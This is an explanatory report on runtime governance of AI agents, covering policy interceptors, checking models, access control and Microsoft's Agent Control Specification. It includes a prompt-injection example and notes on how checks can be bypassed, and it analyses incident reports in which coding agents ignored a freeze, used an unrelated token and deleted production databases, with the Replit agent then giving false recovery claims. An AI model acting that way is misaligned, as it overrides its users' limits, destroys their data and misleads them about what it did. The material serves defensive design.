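# Governance built into AI agent systems: intercepting layers, second-model checks, and identity and access management

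## How an agent acts, and where a rule can be enforced

In an AI agent, ordinary software runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model proposes. The model proposes each action as a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, for example to send an email to a certain address or refund a certain sum. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and change records in business systems. They already have rules for all of this work, mostly in documents. A refund policy in a staff handbook works because employees read it and answer for what they do. To enforce the same policy on an agent, software must check each action against it before the action takes effect.

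Governance by design means building rules into the structure of a system, not only into documents and reviews. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book by an IBM architect that reports no measurements, gives a strict version in which the architecture must authorise every autonomous act, log it and keep it reversible. The argument for governance by design is mostly about timing. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) calls controls "structurally late" when they exist only in documentation, prompts or after-the-fact review, because an agent can finish the action before anyone looks. The phrase "governance by design" is older than agents. *Saving Governance-By-Design*, a law article on disputes over matters such as encryption and digital rights management, argues that rules built into technology can hide the political choices behind them. Similarly, people in a company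 may stop asking who chose a refund limit once it is written into code.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) limits run-time enforcement to cases where software can observe the event before it happens, the rule is definite enough to apply, the interruption is tolerable, and a later review would come too late. "No refund above $500 without a manager's approval" meets all four conditions. "Treat customers fairly" is not definite enough, so it is left to training, design and audit.

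### One turn of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The software around the model, which Bolin calls the harness, builds a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt is a list containing general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on file and network permissions, a description of the user's working folder and, at the end, the user's request.

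The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call. In Bolin's example, it returns a call to a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The model has only described the command at this point. The harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the list, and sends the longer list back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn, and it ends when the model returns a message for the user without another tool call.

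The obvious place for a check is between the description of a command and its execution, but there are others. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) identifies seven moments in the loop when software can observe an agent and step in.

| Moment in the loop | What a check can examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | The intended steps as a whole | A plan to read customer records and then email an outside address |
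| Context retrieval | Documents and search results on their way to the model | A file that the user has no right to read |
| Tool selection | Whether this agent may use this tool | A support agent that selects the payroll tool |
| Argument generation | The values in the call | A refund of $5,000 where the limit is $500 |
| Action commit | The finished call, just before it leaves the system | An email about to go out |
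| Output return | The tool's result, before the model receives it | A web page with an instruction hidden in it |
| Audit emission | The record of the action | A log entry that lacks the approver's name |

Tallam observes that most existing systems check an action at the moment of commit, because the tool's programming interface is already there. Commit is also the last point at which the system can block an action. After that, the system has to undo it, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. However, a check at commit has little information about what the agent meant to achieve. A check on the plan would have much more, but many agents never write a separate plan that software could inspect.

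### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker than a check

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt. In Codex, one message in the prompt lists the folders the model may write to and when it should ask the user for permission. Codex also runs shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can do even if the model ignores that message. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools offered by other software, have to provide their own safeguards.

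In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain the difference between prompt instructions and permissions in terms of probability. An agent whose prompt forbids emailing customer data without approval is less likely to propose such an email, but the prompt cannot block the email if the model proposes it anyway. An agent without permission to send email cannot send one, however its model behaves. The argument is conceptual, and experiments are needed to measure how often prompt-only rules fail in practice.

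The weakness becomes serious when somebody tries to exploit it. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

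This problem looks much like SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed that by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database engine never executes. According to David C, language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Codex does label each item in its list with a role, and the roles have an order of priority. Developers can also train models to favour real instructions over text that merely looks like one, or mark outside text as untrusted. These measures make an attack harder, but David C thinks that they may never remove the risk completely, and that designers should therefore rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

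A check outside the model can still be wrong. Besanson simulated a procurement agent over 50 random seeds and found no violations of hard rules when software checked exact rules before each action, but that result follows almost directly from the set-up. The runs in which Besanson introduced errors into the rules and failures into the enforcement are more informative. In those runs, the remaining violations grew with the error rate of the checks, not with the number of opportunities to break a rule. If the outside check is itself a language model and reads the same hostile text as the agent, that text may mislead the check as well.

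### Decision points and enforcement points

In a check, a decision point determines whether an action may go ahead, and a separate enforcement point allows or blocks it. The terms come from network security and are central to *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), a 2020 publication by NIST, the US standards institute, that draws partly on an older access-control standard called XACML. Traditional corporate networks guarded the perimeter, and a user who had logged in could reach many systems inside. Zero-trust security assumes that an attacker is already inside, so it evaluates each request for a resource separately.

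NIST compares the two components to an airport security checkpoint. Everyone past the checkpoint is trusted, and the checkpoint can do nothing more about them. The checkpoint should therefore be close to the resource, to keep the trusted area as small as possible. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is checking every tool call instead of checking once at the start of a session.

A system can have a decision point without anything to enforce its decisions. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, argues that many companies can already score risks and classify data, but the work continues regardless because there is no enforcement point in its path. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in operational workflows, proposes withholding credentials from the agent so that it cannot call a target system directly. A separate connector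 holds the passwords or keys and must obtain a current allowance before using them for any consequential action.

One decision point can serve many enforcement points, so an organisation can write a rule once and apply it in several places. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested whether the rule stays the same in each place. Shaw built the system tested, Oathpost, which uses one decision point for checks in four locations.

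| Where the check sits | What reaches it | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's own program | All arguments and the tool's definition, but no network destination | 39.5 ms |
| A hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call | The tool name and input that the coding agent reports | 43.9 ms |
| A proxy on the agent's network connection | The destination and the main fields of the request | 54.7 ms |
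| A gateway in front of an MCP server | The tool name and arguments | 91.8 ms |

Wherever a test case could pass through a location, the outcome matched the wrapper's in all 1,865 comparisons per run. The exception was a fault in the hook. One rule capped the number of search results at 100, so every location should have refused a request for 10<sup>30</sup> results. But the hook could not convert integers of 2<sup>53</sup> (about nine quadrillion) or more into a message, so it never consulted the decision point. In fail-closed mode, which refuses an action when the check breaks, Oathpost refused the call but left no record of a decision. In fail-open mode, which was the default, the action proceeds when the check breaks, so an agent could bypass the rule by requesting a large enough number of results.

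Shaw took the timings on a single laptop with synthetic requests, so they give only a rough idea of the delay. Tallam reports much shorter times, a few millionths of a second per rule, but timed only the core of a policy engine. Shaw timed a running system that also cross-checks two engines and writes an audit record. The comparison suggests that evaluating a rule adds very little delay and that most of it comes from the rest of the system.

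### Who is acting, and with what permissions

A decision point needs the caller's identity and permissions as well as the content of the call. Identity and access management (IAM) systems establish who or what is asking and which resources it may use. Authentication confirms an identity, as when a payment server verifies that a request comes from the company's refund agent. Authorisation determines what that identity may do. For example, the refund agent may issue refunds but not change salaries.

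Organisations commonly write authorisation rules in one of two ways. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, so any agent with the role "analyst" may search company filings and fetch documents, and nothing else. Under attribute-based access control, permission also depends on circumstances, so the same analyst may open a filing only from a device with up-to-date software.

Least privilege means giving an actor only the permissions its present task needs, for only as long as it needs them. An agent scheduling one meeting, for example, gets access to the attendees' calendars until it has booked the meeting. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists ways organisations depart from this, such as giving an email assistant write access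 to every inbox. It also describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to approve payments. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The audit log looks normal because every action carries the agent's legitimate identity.

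Tallam proposes a structural limit on permissions when a person delegates to one agent and that agent delegates to another. If K<sub>i</sub> is the set of permissions at one step of the chain, the next step must satisfy K<sub>i+1</sub> ⊆ K<sub>i</sub>, so permissions can shrink as they pass along but never grow. This limits the damage from an attacker who takes over the last agent to what the permissions passed down to it allow. Somebody still has to choose sensible permissions at the start, which is hard to do for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Their other questions include how to use OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access through tokens. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing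 Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

### Three families of mechanism

The mechanisms that turn a written rule into a check on an agent fall into three families, and each answers a different question.

An interceptor is software that stops a tool call or message and lets it pass only after checking that it complies with the organisation's rules. Many interceptors apply policy as code, meaning rules in a machine-readable language that engineers can test and version like other software. A semantic interceptor assesses what an action means in context, usually with a language model. It could, for instance, catch a message that promises a customer compensation without using the word "compensation".

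Dual-model patterns address whether an action matches what the user asked for by using a second model to limit or check the model that plans the actions. A second model that approves or blocks actions is called a checking model. In other designs, the second model handles untrusted text so that the planning model never reads it. Checks that rely on a model's judgement make two kinds of mistakes. Their false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions they let through, and their false positive rate is the share of harmless actions they block.

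IAM answers who is acting and with what authority.

A refund agent with a $500 limit shows why an organisation might want all three kinds of control. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden text that directs a $400 refund to a stranger's account. The amount is within the limit and the agent has permission to issue refunds, so only a comparison with the original request would reveal the problem. If an employee openly asks for a $5,000 refund, the action matches the request, so the limit has to block it. If the employee asks for a colleague's salary, the agent can't disclose it because it has no access to payroll. The controls overlap in practice, since a checking model that reviews every tool call also acts as an interceptor.

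Companies and researchers use different names for intercepting layers and checking models. ISACA uses the term "intervention layer", and Deloitte uses "agent action enforcement layer" (*Governing Agentic AI Through an Agent Action Enforcement Layer*). Besanson calls the check before an action a "Pre-Action Gate". Product documents may call a checking model a critic, classifier, judge or reviewer.

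## Deleted production databases: instructions without enforcement

In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small company's production database, which holds an application's live data. Neither case involved an attacker or a hidden instruction. Both agents were given written instructions that should have ruled out the deletion, but their access permissions allowed it.

### Replit, July 2025

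Replit runs a website where an agent builds software from a user's plain-language requests, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin was using Replit to build an app for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software companies.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production systems. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". In its own account, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and reports that the agent kept changing code during the freeze. Replit had no setting that could enforce a freeze, so the rule existed only as text in the conversation.

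The agent also had direct access to the production database during development work, because the app used one database for both development and production. Developers normally test changes on a separate database filled with test data, and SaaStr had assumed that Replit worked this way. After nine days of work, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles from the production database.

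According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the data because it "panicked" when some database queries came back empty. That word comes from the agent's answer when Lemkin questioned it. A language model generates such an answer after the event, from the text in its context, so the answer is weak evidence of what caused the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the agent had deleted production data, and he called this "unacceptable".

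The agent also made false statements afterwards. Lemkin said that it had fabricated reports and user data. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, and criticised Lemkin for taking the model's word. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. Users therefore need a way to check their backups without relying on the agent.

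### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad promised to separate development from production databases, make restoring easier and add a planning-only mode. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported the separation as a beta release that same month.

Replit now enforces the separation. According to its *Development and production databases*, the agent can create and alter tables in the development database but cannot change the production database. It can read production data through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. At that point, Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The user can still lose data by mistake. For example, if someone renames a table and does not confirm the rename when asked, Replit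 drops the data in it.

Older apps took longer to fix. Replit's previous system let development and production share one database, and the company still publishes instructions for checking whether an app is set up this way. The restriction applies to databases that Replit manages, so it would presumably not protect an outside database that a user connects by storing its connection details among the app's secrets.

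Replit's planning-only mode did not always work. Replit (2025) launched Plan mode on 5 September, and Replit's *Plan Mode* described it as planning "without modifying your project's code or data". In April 2026, Replit (2026) fixed a fault in which the software had "silently ignored" the switch to Plan mode if a user turned it on after the first message. A user also complained in a forum thread, *Plan vs Build in the new Replit UI*, that the agent was making changes in plan mode, though this is a single anecdote.

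Replit has since retired the switch. In its current guide, Replit tells users to ask for a plan in ordinary language and to "say explicitly when you want a plan without changes". A user who wants no changes to the code must again rely on an instruction, as Lemkin did. An ignored instruction should do less damage now, because the agent cannot write to the production database and users can roll code back to an earlier checkpoint.

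Other recent features make recovery easier or give the agent more freedom. Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists optional daily backups of production databases, added in September, and a monitoring agent, added in October, that investigates faults in live apps. With an experimental setting turned on, this agent publishes its fixes without waiting for human review.

### PocketOS, April 2026

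PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting provider, Railway, confirmed the main facts in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

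The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. This required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent the token to Railway's programming interface (API) in a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

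When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted the rules it had broken. One was never to guess. Another prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The rule's purpose clearly covers the deletion, but a filter that looked only for dangerous git commands would have allowed it. Turning a written rule into a check therefore requires working out which other actions could cause the same harm.

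Crane and Railway disagree about how much of the fault lay in Railway's design.

| Point | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Token permissions | Every token has full power over the API, and nothing warned PocketOS of this | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account, and the creation screen did not make the choice clear |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they disappeared with the data | Railway also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters |
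| Recovery | PocketOS restored a copy three months old | Railway later recovered all the data |

The accounts of the tokens can be reconciled. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, such as one project or environment. Crane also wanted limits on what a token can do, and Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token that could change domains but not delete storage. The two posts differ on recovery because Crane wrote before Railway had restored the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The interruption still did harm, because customers arrived on the Saturday to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

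Railway's website already had a safeguard that would have helped. When a user deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the user could cancel in that time. The API had no such delay, but Railway has since added one that also covers backups. An agent with a powerful token can still order a deletion, but the owner now has two days to notice and cancel it.

### Which controls would have stopped the deletions

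Nobody has re-run either incident with different controls, so any answer is an inference from how the systems worked.

| Control | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A database login without write access | A token limited to domain settings or to staging |
| Interceptor with exact rules | A freeze setting that blocks every change | A rule that holds every `volumeDelete` request for a person's approval |
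| Checking model | A comparison of the command with the freeze instruction | A comparison of the deletion with the staging task |

Of these controls, permissions have the strongest case. With a read-only login, the Replit agent could still have proposed the same command, but the production database would have rejected it. Replit chose essentially this remedy. At PocketOS, if the token had been restricted to domain settings, Railway's API would have rejected the deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume. A staging-only token would probably have worked too. These controls act only when the request reaches the resource.

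An interceptor could have acted slightly earlier, but only if the request passed through it. Railway offers an MCP server with a fixed set of tools, which Abdelwahab recommends as a safer route for agents. The PocketOS agent instead sent its request directly to the API from a command line, so a check in front of the MCP server would never have received it. A hook on shell commands or a proxy able to read the agent's network traffic could have caught the request. A check in Railway's API itself could also have caught it, and would cover every route. Crane asks for a confirmation step in the API that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message or email.

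For Replit, an exact rule would have needed the freeze to be a setting that software could read. A filter for dangerous database commands would have been less reliable, because a coding agent can put such a command in a script and run the script. Blocking all changes during a freeze is cruder but harder to get around. It would also have stopped the unauthorised code edits, which read-only database access would not have.

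Lemkin's instructions were explicit, so a checking model that received them would have had a good chance of objecting. At PocketOS, it could have objected twice, first when the agent took a token from an unrelated file and again when the agent proposed a deletion nobody had requested. But the deletion request identified the volume only by a string of characters and didn't mark it as production. If the checking model had accepted the agent's belief that the volume belonged to staging, it might have approved the deletion as a harmless repair. Anthropic offers this kind of checking model in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code.

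### How much of this is new

Much of what went wrong would be familiar to database administrators, who have seen people run commands on the wrong system and badly written scripts delete live data. Separate databases, narrow permissions and independent backups are standard precautions against both. Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from an ordinary deployment script. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer, sungkhum, asked whether the company would change its design. Another customer replied that users should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key "in a random file".

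This view explains why the deletions were possible and is right about the most effective remedies, but it explains less well why the deletions happened. A script that manages domains does only what its author wrote, even if its token could also delete databases, so the excess permission stays unused until the script has a bug or somebody steals the token. The PocketOS agent met an obstacle, chose deletion as the solution and then searched for a credential that would allow it. An agent that chooses its own actions can use permissions its task never needed, so a review of its permissions has to include every credential it can reach, not just those somebody deliberately gave it.

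A human engineer could make the same bad choice. Abdelwahab argues that agents differ from people in degree, because they work faster, take more steps, and can drift from what the user wanted in how they interpret a task. A person who realises they have made a serious mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may do more damage trying to repair it. This is the view of a company defending its product, and Abdelwahab gives no measurements, but it fits the Replit case, where the agent gave false information about recovery after the deletion.

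Unlike scripts, agents also accept instructions in ordinary language. Because an agent follows most of them, a user can easily mistake an instruction for a control. Crane drew the same distinction after the PocketOS deletion, calling system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

Similar reports have continued. In July 2026, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and how backups restored only part of the data. In September, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

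## Microsoft's Agent Control Specification: coded rules checked at eight points

In June 2026, Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open format for writing an organisation's rules once and checking an agent against them while it runs. The rules sit in files outside the prompt, and software can evaluate them at eight points between the start and the end of a session. ACS is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, a larger open-source package that Microsoft (2026) released in April. The toolkit also provides agent identities, sandboxes and audit logs.

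ACS separates decisions from enforcement. The program that runs the agent, which Microsoft calls the host, pauses at one of the eight points and sends the ACS engine a description of what is happening. The engine (the decision point) returns a verdict, and the host (the enforcement point) carries it out.

### The eight points

Microsoft calls the eight points where rules are checked "intervention points". Its *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the guide that accompanies the engine's code, lists what a rule can examine at each one. The examples here use a hypothetical support agent at a bank.

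| Point | What a rule can examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | The agent's configuration, before the session begins | A test agent that starts with a login for the live database |
| `input` | The user's request, before the loop begins | A request to open another customer's account |
| `pre_model_call` | The messages, context and tool definitions on their way to the model | A confidential memo among the retrieved documents |
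| `post_model_call` | The model's response, before the host acts on it | A response that proposes closing an account |
| `pre_tool_call` | The tool's name and the arguments of one call | A refund of $5,000 where the limit is $500 |
| `post_tool_call` | The tool's result, before it goes back to the agent | A customer record marked "VIP" |
| `output` | The complete final answer to the user | A full card number in the reply |
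| `agent_shutdown` | Details and summaries of the finished session | A session that ended without a record of its approvals |

The four points around the model and the tools recur on every turn of the loop, so an agent that makes 100 tool calls passes `pre_tool_call` 100 times. Most of the eight points match one of Tallam's seven moments, but ACS has no separate point for the agent's plan. A rule can examine a plan only if the model writes it out, for instance in a response that reaches `post_model_call`.

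The right point for a rule depends on when the relevant fact becomes available. The size of a refund is in the tool call's arguments, so a rule can check it before the call. A customer's risk category may appear only in the record the agent fetches, in which case the rule has to run at `post_tool_call`. The tool has already run by then, so the rule can still keep the record from the model, but a rule at that point could not undo an action such as a payment.

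### One check from start to finish

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a small email agent that is supposed to write only to people inside the organisation. Suppose the model proposes a call to `send_email` with the recipient `partner@example.net` and the text "Hello."

The host first builds a snapshot, a structured record of the agent's situation. This rule needs only the tool's name and arguments, but a snapshot can also contain the user's role, earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. The engine stores nothing between checks, so the host has to supply all of this each time.

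The engine then reads the manifest, a short configuration file that connects rules to points. The tutorial's manifest attaches one policy to `pre_tool_call` and `post_tool_call`. It also specifies where the snapshot holds the tool's name and arguments, and lists `send_email` as a tool with "internal" clearance. The engine uses the snapshot and the manifest to assemble the rule's input, which consists of the point in the loop, the email's recipient and text, and the tool with its clearance.

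At this stage, evidence providers, which Microsoft calls "annotators", can add annotations to the input. An evidence provider may be a classifier, a language model or an outside service, such as a scanner for personal data. The email example doesn't use any evidence providers.

A policy engine now evaluates the rule. The tutorial's rule is in Rego, a language for stating rules about structured data, and a program called Open Policy Agent evaluates Rego rules. The email rule has a default and three conditions, all three of which must hold for a denial.

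| Line of Rego | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}` | Allow the call unless another rule applies |
| `input.intervention_point == "pre_tool_call"` | The tool has not run yet |
| `input.tool.name == "send_email"` | The tool is the email tool |
| `endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.net")` | The recipient's address ends in this outside domain |

The proposed email meets all three conditions, so the engine returns `deny` with the reason `external_recipient_blocked`, and the host does not run the email function. An email to `customer@example.com` does not meet the last condition, so the default applies and the host sends it.

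ACS had four verdicts when Microsoft announced it: `allow`, `deny`, `warn` and `escalate`. `warn` lets the action proceed but records or displays a warning. `escalate` sends the action to an approval system, and the host must block the action if no such system is available. The current documentation, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, adds a fifth verdict, `transform`, with which the host substitutes a changed version of the value. The tutorial uses it to remove a tracking code from an email before sending. Microsoft has also added built-in support for Cedar, another policy language, and a manifest section for configuring approvals. ACS remains a public preview, so its details may change again.

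The engine is fail-closed, meaning it returns `deny` when it cannot complete a check. The tutorial demonstrates this with a deliberate mistake in the manifest, which directs the engine to a tool name missing from the snapshot.

### Faults in a coded rule

The tutorial's policy is to block external recipients, but its rule blocks only addresses that end in `@example.net`, so the host would send an email to any other outside domain. This is a shortcut in a teaching example, but any real rule that lists what is forbidden and allows everything else can easily have the same fault. A safer rule would deny by default and allow only the organisation's own domain.

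The rule has smaller gaps too. Rego's comparison is case-sensitive, so `partner@EXAMPLE.NET` would pass, although mail systems ignore case in domains. If a developer later added a cc field to the email tool, the rule would ignore it. The rule that removes tracking codes replaces the entire text of the email with a fixed sentence, so an email on another subject would lose its content. None of these problems shows up in the tutorial's three test emails.

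However, an engineer who suspects one of these gaps can confirm it in seconds, because a coded rule is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same verdict for the same input. One test with a capitalised address shows whether the gap exists, and repeating the test after a correction shows whether it has closed. A security team can also read the rule and see exactly what it covers. An instruction in a prompt allows neither, because a model that refuses a request today may accept a different wording of it tomorrow. This is the main argument for deterministic checks, and it applies only where the facts that decide the case are available as data.

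### When no field contains the answer

Some policies depend on a judgement. Suppose a company forbids emails that reveal unannounced financial results. No field in the tool call records whether an email does this, but a classifier can read the draft and return a score. The host's snapshot and the classifier's score then go into the policy input, and a Rego rule could deny the email if the score is above 0.8 and the recipient is outside the company.

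This arrangement lets the company change the threshold without touching the classifier and add rules that no score can override, such as a fixed limit on refunds. But only the last step, applying the rule, is deterministic, so if the classifier gives a revealing email a low score, the rule will allow it. Amazon and Google go further and let a model judge compliance with some rules written in English.

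In *One requirement, many failure paths*, Microsoft tested both kinds of control on a demonstration agent for bank support. It used its own tool, ASSERT, which turns a written requirement into test conversations, runs them against the agent and has a judge assess the results.

The first requirement was for the agent to have verified authorisation before reading or changing the data of customers in sensitive risk categories. The agent already had a correct check for this, but only for deposit accounts. The bank's loan, brokerage and client-record services came later, and their code never called the check. On 72 prompts, the original agent's rate of forbidden behaviour was 8%. A stronger prompt lowered this to 6%, a difference of only one or two cases. A Rego rule that tested the risk category in every service lowered it to zero. None of the three versions mishandled legitimate requests.

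In the second test, users claimed authority they had not proved and pressed the agent to act on it. These requests looked like ordinary ones in every field, so Microsoft used a classifier. On 120 new cases, the classifier and a stronger prompt both eliminated the forbidden behaviour. But with the stronger prompt, the agent mishandled 47% of the legitimate behaviour tested, for example by refusing an authorised request. The figure was 27% with the classifier, the same as for the original agent.

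The results support using a rule when a field settles the question and a classifier otherwise. They come from synthetic conversations with a single demonstration agent, and Microsoft warns that they do not show how common such failures are in production. A 27% rate would be far too high for a real bank, even though the classifier did not cause it.

### The 60-prompt test

Microsoft's best-known figure for the toolkit, a 26.67% violation rate, is older than ACS. In an April 2026 post about MCP, Microsoft reported running 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, against an agent protected only by its prompt. Microsoft concluded that more than one in four adversarial scenarios had succeeded.

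Microsoft's *Benchmark*, the description stored with the test's code, explains the method. The prompts come in four groups of 15:

- direct commands to do harm, such as deleting a database table
- attempts to override the agent's instructions
- false claims of authority or of an emergency
- valid requests, such as reading a file

The 26.67% violation rate comes from 12 violations in 45 adversarial prompts. With the toolkit's coded controls, there were no violations, and all 15 valid requests went through.

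However, the agent with the safety prompt was a program that "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt", according to the description. It catches about 80% of direct violations and about 30% of attempts to override its instructions. Its average response took 0.02 milliseconds, while Microsoft estimates that a call to a real model takes 200 milliseconds or more. The 26.67% therefore depends on how the simulation was programmed and is not evidence of how often a real model breaks the rules in its prompt. The same weakness affects a second claim, that the controls reduced the agent's output by 98%.

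The test shows a little more about the coded controls, which worked as their programmers intended. They allowed only database queries that read data and only files in one folder, so they blocked a deletion however the prompt justified it. But the valid requests were all kinds of reading that the controls permitted, and real work is more varied. Even if the 15 valid requests had been a random sample of real work, blocking none of them would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 18%.

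The results also appear on the package page of *Agent Control Plane* (2025), an open-source project whose controls the test was written to evaluate, so they cannot measure ACS. The bank-support tests are better evidence for ACS because they ran a working agent with and without the ACS controls.

### What a check costs in time

According to the April post, policy evaluation adds less than a millisecond per call. The published timings support this figure for the part they cover. On a Windows workstation in March, Microsoft (2026) measured a median of 0.011 milliseconds for a policy with one rule and 0.030 milliseconds for one with 100 rules. The median was about 0.1 milliseconds with the audit log and the rest of the enforcement code included.

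These timings also predate ACS, and they leave out the slower steps a check may include. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives 5 to 50 milliseconds for a governed message between agents on different machines, mostly for verifying signatures and crossing the network. Shaw's timings for a complete system were near the top of that range or above it. A language model that supplies evidence would add far more time, since each judgement requires a separate model call. A company that wants fast checks could reserve the model for risky tools and use plain rules for the rest.

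### Actions that never reach the check

ACS can only check actions that the host submits to it. The bank's loan service had this problem before Microsoft changed the agent, because a correct check existed but the service's code did not call it. The PocketOS deletion is a harder case because a host running ACS would have submitted the agent's shell command to `pre_tool_call`, but a rule written for Railway's official tools would not have matched it.

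Aviatrix, which sells network firewalls, makes the same objection on a larger scale. A company may run agents from a vendor, agents built years ago and agents that an attacker has taken over, and nothing guarantees that each one loads the company's policy. Aviatrix responds by converting ACS rules into firewall rules, because agents have to use the network to reach other systems. The firewall then blocks forbidden destinations even for agents without ACS. It is less suited to enforcing rules about the content of a call, such as a refund limit, when the destination is permitted.

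A mistake in the set-up can also switch the protection off. The toolkit refuses an action if an error occurs while evaluating it, but its policy evaluator allows everything if no policies are loaded, according to Microsoft's list of limitations. A developer could install the toolkit, forget the policy files and still see the agent listed as "governed" on a dashboard. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies every action unless a rule explicitly allows it.

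The enforcement code has also had gaps. In the April post, Microsoft wrote that a system of four privilege levels "enforces least-privilege". But Microsoft's *Releases* describes those levels as "previously stubs", meaning placeholder code, in the notes for May's version 3.6.0, the update that made them enforce real boundaries. Version 4.0.0, released on 1 June, closed several ways around the authorisation checks. Such repairs are normal for young software, but they give buyers a reason to test that forbidden actions fail, and to repeat the test after each update.

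### Harm from several permitted actions

In April 2026, the toolkit checked each tool call separately. Microsoft gives the example of an agent allowed to read a customer database and post to Slack, the workplace messaging service. The agent could read the customer list and then post it in a public channel, and both actions would pass.

An ACS rule can prevent this because the snapshot can include the agent's earlier actions. When the agent reads the customer list, the host labels the data, for example as "confidential". When the agent later tries to post to Slack, the host includes that label in the snapshot. The manifest records the Slack tool's clearance, and a Rego rule can deny the call if the label exceeds it. Microsoft's June announcement presents this as the main thing ordinary access control lacks. A Slack token may be safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent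 has read a confidential document.

However, the engine does not collect the history itself, so the host has to label the data correctly, keep the labels through the session and send them with each later call. If the host loses a label when the agent summarises a document or hands work to another agent, the rule will receive a history without it and allow the post. Labelling the whole session is safer but cruder, because once the agent had read one confidential file, the rule would block every later message to a public channel, including harmless ones. Other researchers have worked on formal rules about whole sequences of actions.

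Microsoft's April plans also included having agents declare what they intend to do before they do it. Version 3.5.0 of the toolkit, released on 8 May, added a feature of this kind. An agent declares its intended actions and obtains approval, and the toolkit then checks for departures from the declaration as the agent proceeds. ACS has no separate point for checking an agent's plan, but the declaration gives rules something close to a plan to check, provided that the agent declares its intentions accurately.

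### One set of rules for many frameworks

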